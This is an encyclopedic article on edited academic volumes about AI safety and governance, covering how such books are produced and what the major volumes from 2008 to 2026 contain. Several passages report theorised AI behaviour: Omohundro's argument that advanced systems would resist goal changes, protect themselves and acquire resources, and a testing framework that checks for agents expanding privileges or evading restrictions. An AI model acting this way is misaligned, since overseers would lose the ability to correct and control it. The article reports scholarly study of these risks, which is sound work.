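# Edited academic volumes and handbooks on AI safety and AI governance

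## What is an edited academic volume, and how is one made?

An edited academic volume is a scholarly book whose chapters come from different authors. One or more editors, usually academics, choose and assemble the chapters, and a publisher sells the book. A large edited volume meant to survey a whole field is called a handbook or companion. Since the late 2000s, publishers have issued a number of edited volumes on the risks, safety and governance of artificial intelligence. Two of the best known are *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, edited by Roman Yampolskiy (CRC Press, 2018, though dated 2019 in some library records), and *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen and colleagues (2022).

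AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. AI governance means the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Much of the writing on both subjects first appeared on blogs, in research institutes' reports and on preprint servers, where authors post papers without waiting for formal review. This is partly because many early writers worked outside university departments, and partly because computer scientists are used to posting their work immediately, whereas a book can take years.

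### Neighbouring formats

The historian Peter Webster, in *The Edited Collection* (2020), defines an edited collection as a set of pieces by different authors, each about as long as a journal article. An editor must select the pieces, and the publisher must present them as one coherent book under a title that defines its scope.

A monograph differs from an edited volume in that it carries a single argument from start to finish. Publishers distinguish the two less sharply. Taylor & Francis's *T&F Books Author Publishing Guidelines* lists edited collections under research monographs, and university libraries are the main buyers of both. A textbook has a different audience. Edinburgh University Press's *Series proposal guidelines* defines it as the main text for a recognised course, aimed at students with little or no prior knowledge. The press sends textbook proposals to lecturers in the subject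 for an extra round of review.

Conference proceedings are harder to tell apart, because many edited volumes begin at a conference. For Webster the difference lies in how much the editor does. Proceedings are the record of an event: the organisers presume that every paper will go in, subject to some basic tests of quality, and the texts change little afterwards. The editor of a volume drops some of the papers, finds others that nobody gave at the event, and often presses authors to revise. (In computer science the usual order is different again. Referees review the papers before the conference, and the proceedings come out with it.)

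A journal's special issue also gathers articles on one theme under chosen editors. The journal *Security and Safety*, for instance, invited papers on security and safety in AI, due by August 2024, with four guest editors from universities in China, Italy and Germany. But a special issue is part of a continuing journal, and readers rarely expect it to cover a subject as fully as a book.

Webster also excludes collections of reprints. In his sense of the term, nearly everything in an edited collection is new. Publishers are less strict. Taylor & Francis usually accepts a limited amount of previously published material. Oxford University Press warns editors that it may not be able to publish volumes that include such material or that grew out of a conference, but it will consider their reasons.

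Handbooks meet Webster's tests but are made differently. They rarely start from a conference or an open call; the editors divide up the subject in advance and solicit a chapter for each part. They are also much bigger. Taylor & Francis expects a general introduction and 35 to 40 chapters of about 8,000 words, or roughly 300,000 words in all, while Emma Brennan, editorial director at Manchester University Press, recommends 80,000 to 100,000 words and eight to fourteen contributors for an ordinary volume. Webster adds that handbooks tend to cover subjects already considered important, and rarely emerging fields. One historian he interviewed thought the genre conservative and, at worst, an invitation for established scholars to summarize old work. Webster acknowledges the risk but points out that British assessors have graded some handbook chapters as world-leading research.

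### From proposal to contract

The prospective editor writes a proposal, often before most of the chapters exist. Taylor & Francis, which owns CRC Press, typically asks for a table of contents, chapter abstracts, details of the contributors, the courses that might use the book, and a list of competing titles with their strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't require the contributors to have agreed yet, as long as the editor indicates which of them have committed.

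These commercial questions seem to have influenced the publisher's description of the 2018 volume. According to that description, Yampolskiy's book "would be the first" to take on the challenge of building safe and secure AI, and "no similar book currently exists" on the technical side. "Would be" is odd for a finished book, but Taylor & Francis staff now draft such descriptions from the proposal, so this one probably began as a pitch to the publisher.

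A commissioning editor, the employee who acquires books, reads the proposal first and can reject it. If it passes, outside specialists review it. Taylor & Francis normally obtains two or three reviews, which usually takes six to eight weeks, and may ask reviewers what topics are missing, what books compete with it, and whether they would want a copy. A publishing committee of commissioning editors and their managers, occasionally joined by someone from marketing or sales, then decides. The company says few proposals fail outright, though many are approved only provisionally until the volume's editor revises them.

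At university presses, academics give the final approval. Cambridge University Press, in its *Core editorial policies for books*, promises that a committee of Cambridge academics approves every contract, usually after at least two outside reviews of the proposal or draft. At Oxford University Press, final approval belongs to the Delegates, senior professors at Oxford or other leading institutions. At CRC Press, by contrast, the publisher's own staff make the final decision. The difference may matter less than it seems, since both academics and staff rely on outside reports and are judging a plan.

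The largest difference from peer review at a journal is that the reviewers of a book proposal see a plan, perhaps with a sample chapter or two, rather than the finished text. They can ask the editor to add a topic or rethink the structure, but they cannot reject a chapter that has not been written. They also know who wrote the proposal. Oxford does not usually hide the author's name, because it holds that a reviewer needs to know the author's background, whereas journals often hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other.

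Some presses add a second review, of the complete manuscript. According to the Association of University Presses' handbook, *Best Practices for Peer Review of Scholarly Books* (2022), a university press contract usually makes publication depend on reviews of the complete manuscript and on the approval of a faculty board. The press generally commissions two reviewers, allows them at least six to eight weeks, and offers each an honorarium in cash or books. Their reports are advisory, so a press can go ahead after one hostile report if the other is supportive and the author answers the criticism well. The University Press of Florida, in its *Volume Editor Guide*, tells volume editors to deliver the complete manuscript for peer review.

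Other publishers do not promise this. In *Ready to publish your book?*, its outline of the process, Taylor & Francis lists a review of every proposal but says only that the writing phase "may include peer reviews". Oxford University Press's public statement on peer review describes a procedure for monographs, with at least two reviewers in a straightforward case, and allows for variation between titles. It contains no separate procedure for edited volumes.

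### Recruiting, drafting and reviewing the chapters

The editor has to find authors, with or without a contract. Handbook editors invite them. Some publishers favour an open call instead. IGI Global gives its editors a template for the call, with suggested topics, deadlines for proposals and full chapters, and a description of the review process. West Point Press, in its *Edited Volume Guidance*, also prefers a specific call, because the format's main weakness is that a book can end up as "a mishmash of loosely related essays". Brennan advises editors who start from a conference to tell the speakers beforehand which questions a chapter must address, and that only some of the papers will get in.

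Editors have the most power during selection and less afterwards. Brennan asks would-be editors whether they are ready to criticise and even cut the work of "friends, colleagues and senior figures", which is a fair question because editors tend to invite these people. Webster opens his book with an invented case that he thinks contains every element of the format's bad reputation. Two junior historians accept all the abstracts they receive. By the deadline, seven of twelve drafts have arrived, three of them far too long and one almost unreadable. A senior contributor is unimpressed by their requests for changes, and they back down. They suspect another chapter is superficial but do not know its subject well enough to challenge it. A third author withdraws his paper to send it to a better-regarded journal.

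Contributors also have a veto. According to its guide *Edited Volumes*, Cambridge University Press cannot legally print a chapter without a signed contract from everyone who wrote it, and it requires all contributors to see and approve the final edited version. If a contributor drops out, the volume editor must find a replacement.

Publishers differ more on who checks the scholarship of the finished chapters than on any other part of the process. Springer Nature's *Book Publishing Policies* defines the editor as the person who invites the authors and "determines the final content". Lockwood Press, a small academic publisher, says that the publisher may review a volume's scope and authorship to judge whether it will sell, but usually leaves the editor to ensure the chapters' academic integrity by whatever method the editor chooses. The British Academy, in its *Notes for Editors*, also leaves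 the arrangements to the editors, but asks them to send each paper to at least one referee who is neither an editor of the volume nor a contributor to it. IGI Global's template offers, as an example of what an editor might announce, review by at least three people who do not know the author's name.

When an editor also writes a chapter, Exon Publications' *Book Chapter: Peer Review Process* requires at least two independent experts to review it and then check the revised version. Exon's editors make the final decision on all other chapters.

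Readers can seldom tell which of these kinds of review a chapter went through. The online edition of the handbook by Bullock and colleagues carried a notice that further articles would appear as they "pass through the review process", but it did not say who reviewed them or how many reviewers there were. Princeton University Library copied the notice into its catalogue in 2022.

Even when outside referees read every chapter, a volume editor can't replace a rejected chapter as easily as a journal editor can replace a rejected submission. The volume editor has usually invited the author by name and shown the publisher a table of contents that includes the chapter, so rejecting it leaves a gap in the book. This probably pushes editors towards asking for one more revision or accepting a weak chapter as it stands.

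### Production and release

Once the press has the manuscript, the scope for change narrows quickly, and production does not include another review of the argument. Taylor & Francis estimates that production takes five to six months, including copyediting, typesetting, proofs and the index. Its copyeditors do not rewrite extensively. The volume editor passes corrections between the press and the contributors, and at UC Press, the University of California's publisher, also settles any disagreement over edits.

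The book then comes out in print and as an e-book, and many publishers also offer individual chapters on their websites. Oxford released its AI governance handbook online first, adding chapters before the book was printed. This spares authors who finish early from waiting for those who are late, a long-standing complaint about edited volumes. Contributors can also release preprints before the book is published. Steven Umbrello and Angelo De Bellis did this with their chapter for Yampolskiy's volume, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, announced in *Steven Umbrello Publishes New Chapter On Designing Safe AI*.

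### What each party gains

Publishers sell edited volumes mainly to libraries. Taylor & Francis, for example, aims its handbooks primarily at the international academic library market and sells institutions access to a database of more than 50,000 handbook and companion chapters. Brennan notes that well-known contributors help sales because readers, and therefore buyers, recognise their names. Penn Press complains in its *Guidelines for Volume Editors* that multi-author volumes seem always to take "vastly more attention and labor" from its staff than single-author books of similar length, which partly explains why publishers hand so much of the work to the editor.

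An edited volume gives a library a survey of a subject that many readers can use, written by authors the editors have already selected. This selection helps in a field whose papers are scattered across blogs and preprint servers, though how much it helps depends on how well the editors chose.

The editor is named on the cover, has a chance to define what a field consists of, and usually writes the introduction, which Brennan calls the key chapter. Taylor & Francis also pays the editor a royalty based on a percentage of its net receipts. Contributors get an invited publication, with a lower risk of rejection than at a journal, and may appear alongside more distinguished scholars. However, the people who hire and promote them may not give the publication much weight.

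The size of that risk depends on the discipline. Webster (2020) reports that in the UK's 2014 national assessment of university research, 99.5 per cent of submissions in medicine and biology were journal articles, while historians submitted one book chapter for every 1.7 articles. Yet humanities scholars are warned against chapters too. In Webster's 2018 survey, which had 363 usable replies, 56 per cent of respondents had been advised against publishing in edited collections during the previous five years, more often by senior colleagues and peers than by formal policy. Just under a third considered chapters essential to the health of their discipline, and only 4 per cent thought scholars should avoid them. When asked about their own careers, four times as many called chapters a waste of time, and 44 per cent ranked them below journal articles.

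The survey covered only the humanities, so it is at best indirect evidence about the computer scientists and political scientists who write on AI. Computer scientists build careers mainly on conference papers, so they probably have even less to gain from a chapter. An author with little to gain has good reason to offer an editor work that is already written or too speculative for a conference, and to send the best new result elsewhere.

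## Which edited volumes cover AI safety and AI governance?

Academic presses published at least a dozen edited volumes on the risks, ethics or governance of AI between 2008 and 2026, even though contributors have weak incentives to write for them. The early volumes were mostly by philosophers, computer scientists and futurists debating machines more intelligent than people. Since 2020, the editors have more often been lawyers, political scientists and ethicists, and most chapters are about AI that companies and governments already use.

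### Before 2016: catastrophe and singularity

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) collects essays by 26 experts on threats such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and totalitarian government. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on long-term risks. Only one of the book's 22 chapters is about AI. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or help to prevent others, and that people misjudge it because they imagine a mind like their own. He also wrote a chapter on the cognitive biases that affect judgements about global risks.

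A single chapter leaves little space for disagreement, and the next volume had far more. Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, asked scientists, philosophers and economists to assess the "technological singularity", the idea that accelerating technology will soon transform human civilisation, perhaps through AI that improves itself. The book has 20 chapters, most of them followed by a short critical reply. (Springer's copyright date for *Singularity Hypotheses* is 2012, but the book went on sale in April 2013.)

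Several of the chapters together make a case for AI safety research. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that it would then lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems produce ever more capable AI systems. In their view, this process could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it, but controlling it would bring enormous benefits. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel defended the claim about an intelligence explosion and found none of the objections to it persuasive.

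Steve Omohundro used a thought experiment about a chess-playing robot to explain why such a system would do harm. He argued that a rational system, whatever its goal, has reasons to protect itself, acquire resources, copy itself and stop anyone from changing its goal, because all of these help it succeed. Even a robot whose only goal is to win at chess could therefore behave antisocially. Omohundro proposed a "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy, which relies on mathematical proofs that a system is safe. Itamar Arel went further and claimed that conflict with humans is inevitable if engineers build general AI on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. He also guessed that a route to such AI would combine reinforcement learning with deep neural networks for perception, a combination that became famous a few years later through game-playing programs.

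Muehlhauser and Louie Helm thought giving an AI human goals was much harder than it sounds. They drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to show that human values are complex and difficult to specify, and recommended starting from theories that define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox warned against reasoning about AI from the human case, since human minds occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky similarly warned that the greatest danger is that people conclude too early that they understand AI. The economist James Miller wrote that a firm that built general AI could earn trillions for its investors, and he thought such incentives might lead it to deliberately make its software incompatible with a safe design.

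The volume included a section of six chapters by sceptics, most of whom attacked the forecast. Theodore Modis argued that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which flattens. Some of his evidence now looks wrong, such as his claim that the number of internet users had stopped growing. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti thought the recent history of AI and neuroscience pointed to a slowdown. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors called belief in the singularity a kind of religious faith because, they said, neither rational argument nor observation supported it.

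If these objections are right, the safety problem is remote, but they do not address whether anyone could solve it. Randal Koene, writing outside the sceptics' section, did consider that question. He said that an AI that learns and adapts while keeping an unchangeable "friendly" goal is an oxymoron, and he preferred copying human minds into computers so that people could keep up with the machines. His objection is more awkward for Omohundro and Muehlhauser than the arguments about S-curves, because he accepts that powerful AI is coming.

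General surveys of AI gave the subject less attention. *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), edited by Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, included a chapter on ethics by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They discussed near-future algorithms, the difficulty of keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence, and when a machine might deserve moral consideration.

### From a conference to a book

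According to the philosopher Vincent Müller in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), his volume grew out of a conference in Oxford in December 2012 on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The Future of Humanity Institute held the conference alongside the annual meeting of researchers who were trying to build AGI. That meeting drew about 150 people, and the vast majority of them also attended the sessions on risk.

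The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Two invited talks brought the possible papers to 13. Nine arrived on time and passed a further check by Müller, who also ran them through plagiarism software. They appeared in 2014 in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. One of the nine was Omohundro's invited talk, so eight of the 39 submissions, or about one in five, were published. Müller had planned to cover impacts as well as risks, but dropped "impacts" from the title because the papers were mainly about risks.

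*Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016) grew out of a journal issue. Müller reports that the issue had about 20,000 downloads from the journal's site in the first year and included three of the journal's five most downloaded papers. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, then suggested a book and published it under its CRC Press name. Müller added two new chapters and revised his editorial, keeping some of the old text.

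Nine of the book's twelve chapters are reprints, so it would hardly count as an edited collection under Webster's definition. Here the reprinting is a strength, because the conference papers had gone through a stricter selection than most publishers require of book chapters. Müller does not say how the two additions were reviewed.

Omohundro opened the argument with his chess program again, which might now be "breaking into computers and robbing banks" to get resources. In the next chapter, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous forecasts about AI, starting with those from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and including one of Omohundro's. They judged the forecasts poor, especially the optimistic ones. Ted Goertzel predicted that progress over the next ten to twenty-five years would depend increasingly on research into general rather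 than specialised AI.

Most of the remaining authors discussed how to make AI safe:

- Miles Brundage examined the plan of supplying an AI with a code of ethics and found serious limits, which he traced to the nature of ethics itself.
- Yampolskiy considered which utility function to give an AI. A utility function assigns a score to each outcome, and the system acts to raise the score. His worry was that it might find a cheap way to satisfy itself without doing anything useful.
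- Ben Goertzel described a design, GOLEM, that he thought might keep its benevolent goals while it improved its own intelligence.
- Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and replaced its rewards with values learned from more "mature" systems.
- András Kornai argued that any sufficiently rational and autonomous agent would come to recognise what is moral, a conclusion he based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's version of Kantian ethics.

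Kornai denied Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The volume does not settle whether he was right, but if he was, much of the work of the other four would be unnecessary.

Anders Sandberg asked whether an emulation of a laboratory animal, a computer copy of its whole brain, could suffer and whether it would have rights. Müller added two authors for the book, Daniel Dewey and Mark Bishop. Dewey examined what people could do if AI went very quickly from human level to far beyond it. Bishop thought people need not worry about this because machines would always lack consciousness, understanding and insight. In his view, people should attend to dangers they know are coming, such as military AI.

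Müller saw Dewey and Bishop as the two sides of a split between "normal ethics" and "existential risks". He wanted both sides to keep talking, because superintelligence might or might not arrive and each side had arguments the other ignored. He also wrote that researchers in his field knew so little about future AI that their work might come to resemble "theological speculation or ideological fervour".

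*The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017), published by Springer, has 14 chapters on how to manage the approach to a singularity. Sotala and Yampolskiy contributed two long survey chapters, one on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one on responses to them. They had already covered the subject in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In the chapter on risks, they explained how AGI might become powerful quickly, for instance because enough hardware to run it already existed when somebody wrote the software. In the chapter on responses, they sorted proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AI, and safer internal design, and found serious problems with many of them. For the short term, they favoured further study of regulation, confinement, merging humans with machines,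 and designs that are easier to control. For the long term, they thought the best prospects were systems that learn human values or that resemble humans.

The same book contains MIRI's technical research agenda, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. MIRI had released an earlier version in 2014. The agenda sets out theoretical problems that Soares and Fallenstein wanted researchers to solve before anyone built highly capable AI, such as how to design an agent that accepts correction. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied professional risk analysis methods to AGI research. Yampolskiy and Andrew Majot considered the possibility that self-improvement brings diminishing returns. Other chapters cover whether anyone can patent the singularity and what psychoanalysis has to offer. One chapter consists of "blog insights" from writers including Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, taken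 from the blogs where much of the field began.

The same few people contributed to several of these volumes. Yampolskiy wrote for the volumes of 2012 and 2016 and edited or co-edited those of 2017 and 2018. Yudkowsky has chapters in the books of 2008, 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2018, and Omohundro made related arguments in 2012, 2016 and 2018. Miller wrote for the 2012 and 2018 volumes and co-edited the 2017 one. Because of this overlap, the 74 chapters in four volumes published over about six years represent less independent work than their number suggests.

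### Two claims to be first

Müller, the editor of *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, and its publisher, CRC Press, both called it the first edited volume on the risks of AI. Two years later, CRC Press described *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* as the first edited volume on the challenges of constructing safe and secure advanced machine intelligence.

The claims are compatible, because a book about risks need not be a book about construction. Both depend heavily on the word "dedicated".

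The main competitor to Müller's book for being first is the 2012 volume by Eden and colleagues, which has a five-chapter part called "Concerns About Artificial Superintelligence" and more on risk elsewhere. Müller cited it in his 2014 editorial, where he complained about the tone of its printed comments. But its subject was the singularity, and long stretches covered human enhancement and cosmic evolution. Earlier collections on machine ethics and robot ethics focused on how a machine should behave morally. Müller's claim therefore holds if it means the first academic book of chapters entirely about AI risk, though several of the arguments had already appeared in 2012. By 2020 the publisher had softened the claim, listing the paperback as "one of the first books".

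The claim for Yampolskiy's volume is harder to assess. Contributors to Müller's book, including Yampolskiy, had already proposed ways to build safer systems, and MIRI's research agenda had appeared in the 2017 book Yampolskiy co-edited. But neither book was wholly about building such systems, so the claim can stand in that limited sense.

The publisher went further in its catalogue description, claiming that the book had no technical rival and that the competing titles were philosophical works for general readers. That is unfair to Müller's volume, a book from the same company that consisted largely of refereed papers from an AI journal. It also overstates how technical Yampolskiy's book is. His book includes work on robot security and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a trained system), but also essays on propaganda and international power politics. In its fuller description,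 the publisher concedes that the chapters range from opinion essays to formal algorithms.

### Handbooks on ethics, law and governance

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, dates the origins of AI policy as a field to about 2016, so governance handbooks could hardly have come much earlier than they did. *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, edited by Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das, followed in 2020. The governance handbook by Bullock and colleagues began to appear online in 2022.

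*The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, came out the same year and has a strong legal slant. Its 28 chapters, in eight parts, cover subjects such as liability, discrimination, data protection, competition law and medicine. The last part has three chapters on national security, autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict. The older concern with controlling advanced AI appears mainly in a chapter by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, and the researcher Richard Ngo. They wrote about automating the supervision of AI systems that act on people's behalf.

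In 2025 Cambridge University Press published *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nathalie Smuha, which is free to download. Its contributors draw lessons from how societies governed earlier technologies and caution against hype.

The 2026 books each cover a narrower part of the subject. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cover only arrangements beyond the nation state, including informal norms and networks as well as institutions. Some contributors explain how existing arrangements work, and others judge them by ethical theories. The handbook has an introduction and 23 other chapters, and is one of the few volumes to give political scientists and philosophers similar prominence.

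Schiff's chapter illustrates the volume's approach. He describes five choices governments face, including central or decentralised authority, strict or light enforcement, and private leadership or shared control. He then compares four existing systems that combine these choices differently: aviation safety, climate policy, organic food labelling and open-source software. Aviation has strict rules and close international coordination. Little of this analysis requires a view on whether AI will ever exceed human intelligence.

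*The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law* was also published in 2026. One of its chapters, *The political economy of AI* (2026), starts from the premise that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective while people in society have different ones, so every system creates winners and losers. It proposes democratic control of algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. The chapter covers five debates, one of which, "value alignment and the impending robot apocalypse", took up most of Müller's volume. The others include privacy and data governance, and explainability and accountability.

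Other volumes are recent or forthcoming. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters by 59 authors on democracy alone, including material on voting methods in a Swiss city and political polarisation on YouTube. Springer Nature has announced the *AI and Ethics Handbook* (Medsker, 2026), another large reference work. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (Engemann, 2026) is the sixth volume in a De Gruyter series on managing risk, after volumes on subjects such as project risk and cybersecurity. Its subtitle, *Ensuring Beneficial Outcomes*, is close to the vocabulary of the early safety volumes, though the series treats AI as one more kind of risk for organisations and societies to manage.

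### Has governance displaced technical safety?

The main volumes, in order of publication, are as follows. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Title | Editors | Publisher | Year | Chapters | Main subject | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Bostrom and Cirkovic | Oxford University Press | 2008 | 22 | Catastrophes of all kinds | No |
| *Singularity Hypotheses* | Eden and colleagues | Springer | 2012 (on sale 2013) | 20 | The singularity, for and against | No |
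| *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* | Müller | CRC Press | 2016 | 12 | Risks of general AI | No |
| *The Technological Singularity* | Callaghan and colleagues | Springer | 2017 | 14 | Managing the approach to advanced AI | No |
| *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* | Yampolskiy | CRC Press | 2018 | 28 | AI safety, partly technical | No |
| *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* | Bullock and colleagues | Oxford University Press | 2022 online, 2024 print | – | AI governance | No |
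| *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* | Voeneky and colleagues | Cambridge University Press | 2022 | 28 | Law, ethics and governance | – |
| *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* | Smuha | Cambridge University Press | 2025 | – | Law, ethics and policy | Yes |
| *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Furendal and Lundgren | Edward Elgar | 2026 | 24 | International governance | – |
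| *The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law* | – | Oxford University Press | 2026 | – | Law and regulation | – |
| *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* | Engemann | De Gruyter | 2026 | – | Risk management | – |

None of the five volumes up to 2018 has law or governance as its main subject. Five of the six since then do, and the Oxford ethics handbook of 2020 would be a sixth if counted. Some of this growth reflects how publishers work. Oxford, Cambridge and Edward Elgar produce handbooks on many subjects, and they were likely to publish several on a new field of law or policy once enough scholars worked in it.

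There were few technical volumes to begin with. Only Yampolskiy's claimed to be mainly technical, and Müller's was partly so. No major press has published an obvious successor. The closest in name are two Springer volumes on the ethics of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a *Call for Chapters* (2025), Ljubisa Bojic and two co-editors said both were under contract and asked for up to ten more chapters. The volumes' subtitles, *Rethinking Society Beyond Human* and *The Challenge of International Alignment*, suggest a focus on philosophy and politics. A smaller press may well have published a technical collection that this list misses.

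Technical research has meanwhile appeared in conference proceedings that have editors and a single theme. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the field's main conferences, gave alignment its own track in 2025. *AAAI-25 Special Track on AI Alignment*, edited by Walsh, Shah and Kolter (2025), collects the papers as a separate issue of the proceedings. The following year's alignment track also appeared as a separate volume of the printed proceedings (AAAI, 2026).

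Students could instead use *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), an open-access textbook for advanced undergraduate and postgraduate courses from CRC Press, which also published the Müller and Yampolskiy volumes. Someone who wants the basics of the field explained in order will probably find the textbook easier to use than 28 chapters by different people.

Career incentives seem to explain the difference better than how quickly chapters go out of date. A legal scholar or political theorist can still get some credit for a handbook chapter, while a computer scientist gets very little. A technical chapter can be out of date before the book is printed, but governance chapters date quickly too. Schiff notes that the arrival of popular generative AI in late 2022 largely blindsided European policymakers who had been working on AI rules for years.

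## What does the 2018 volume on AI safety and security contain?

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* has 28 chapters in two parts. Part I, "Concerns of Luminaries", reprints eleven pieces that first appeared between 2000 and 2017. Part II, "Responses of Scholars", contains seventeen new chapters. The chapters have 46 authors, and the editor, who wrote the preface, brings the number of contributors to 47.

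Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded and directs a cybersecurity laboratory. He has also advised MIRI and written a book on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. This background probably explains why the volume covers both computer security and speculation about machines that nobody had built. In the preface, he reviews past AI failures and asks how people might have prevented them.

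The book has 28 chapters. Those in Part I are in roughly chronological order. Those in Part II are in alphabetical order by the first author's surname, from Bekdash to Warwick, so a chapter on voting theory comes straight after one on robot security. A review in the journal *International Affairs*, quoted on the publisher's page, incorrectly describes the chapters as "organized under three distinct themes: security, artificial intelligence and safety".

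### Reprints and new chapters

The oldest reprint is *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned readers of *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He said his unease began when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. The next chapter is Kurzweil's reply, taken from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He accepted the danger but trusted defensive technology, such as a self-replicating "immune system" to stop runaway nanorobots. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes most thinking about the control of AI before 2000 as extremely speculative, so Joy's essay is a reasonable place to begin.

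The other reprints come from very different places:

- Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, wrote for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and IOS Press printed the paper in its proceedings in February 2008.
- Bostrom and Yudkowsky's essay on the ethics of AI is the one from the 2014 Cambridge handbook.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist, released his paper on "friendly" AI as a preprint in 2014.
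- Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, reported experiments on image recognition. The paper started as a preprint and then went to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2017.
- Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, wrote for the magazine *Axiom* in April 2016. David Brin is a science fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics.

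Trazzi (2018), in *Book Review: AI Safety and Security*, a chapter-by-chapter account on the web forum LessWrong, gives dates for the remaining four papers: K. Eric Drexler's on safe access to superintelligence (2015), Nate Soares's on teaching human values to an AI (2016), Matt Chessen's on automated propaganda (2017), and Bostrom's on openness in AI research (2017).

Many specialists would have known much of Part I already. Häggström (2018), in *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, said he was closely familiar with six of the eleven before he opened the book. (Olle Häggström, a mathematician, contributed a chapter and warned his readers that he had an interest in the book's success.)

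Some of Part II also circulated outside the book. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) appeared as a preprint more than two years before the book came out, and Phil Torres posted a shorter version of his chapter on LessWrong.

The writer of a December 2018 review of Yampolskiy's book on the blog *Bayesian Investor* saw few signs that the scholars were answering the luminaries, as the headings suggest they are, or even that many of the authors knew what the others had written. Jilk's preprint supports this, since it cites Tegmark's paper but none of the other ten reprints. Trazzi did find continuity within Part I, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer Kurzweil and cite Omohundro. Part I therefore works as a short history of the subject, and Part II as a sample of what people were working on around 2017. The arrangement also puts the best-known names first.

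### The goals of advanced AI

Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which he used again in the 2012 and 2016 volumes, comes from this 2008 paper, where he derived its bad behaviour in steps. A system that pursues a goal does better if it understands and can improve its own workings. While improving itself, it has reason to make the goal explicit, and Omohundro thought it would end up with a utility function and act much like the rational agent of economics. As in his 2012 chapter, such a system would resist changes to its goal, protect itself and acquire resources. It would also guard whatever measures its success.

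He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. He allowed for a few exceptional systems that would choose to change their own utility functions.

Critics have asked whether the argument applies to a real chess program. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University research blog, argues that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program chooses among legal moves, and no legal move acquires more computers. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer argued similarly that Google Translate deals only with the next sentence it produces, and that normal engineering does not push it to look much further ahead. He still thought that AIs to which Omohundro's warnings apply would almost certainly arrive someday.

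These objections restrict the argument to systems that can choose among actions in the wider world. Developers now build such systems, and testers look for some of the behaviour Omohundro described. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, checks whether an agent tries to "expand privileges, evade restrictions or exploit its execution environment". This check does not show how often agents do so.

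In his chapter, Drexler proposed getting around the problem by making intelligence the product. One AI system would search for the shortest description of another system capable of open-ended self-improvement. A short description would presumably contain little knowledge of the outside world. The *Bayesian Investor* reviewer thought Drexler was hinting that people could build very powerful AI from fairly specialised components, none of them with long-range goals, and then use it to work out a permanent solution.

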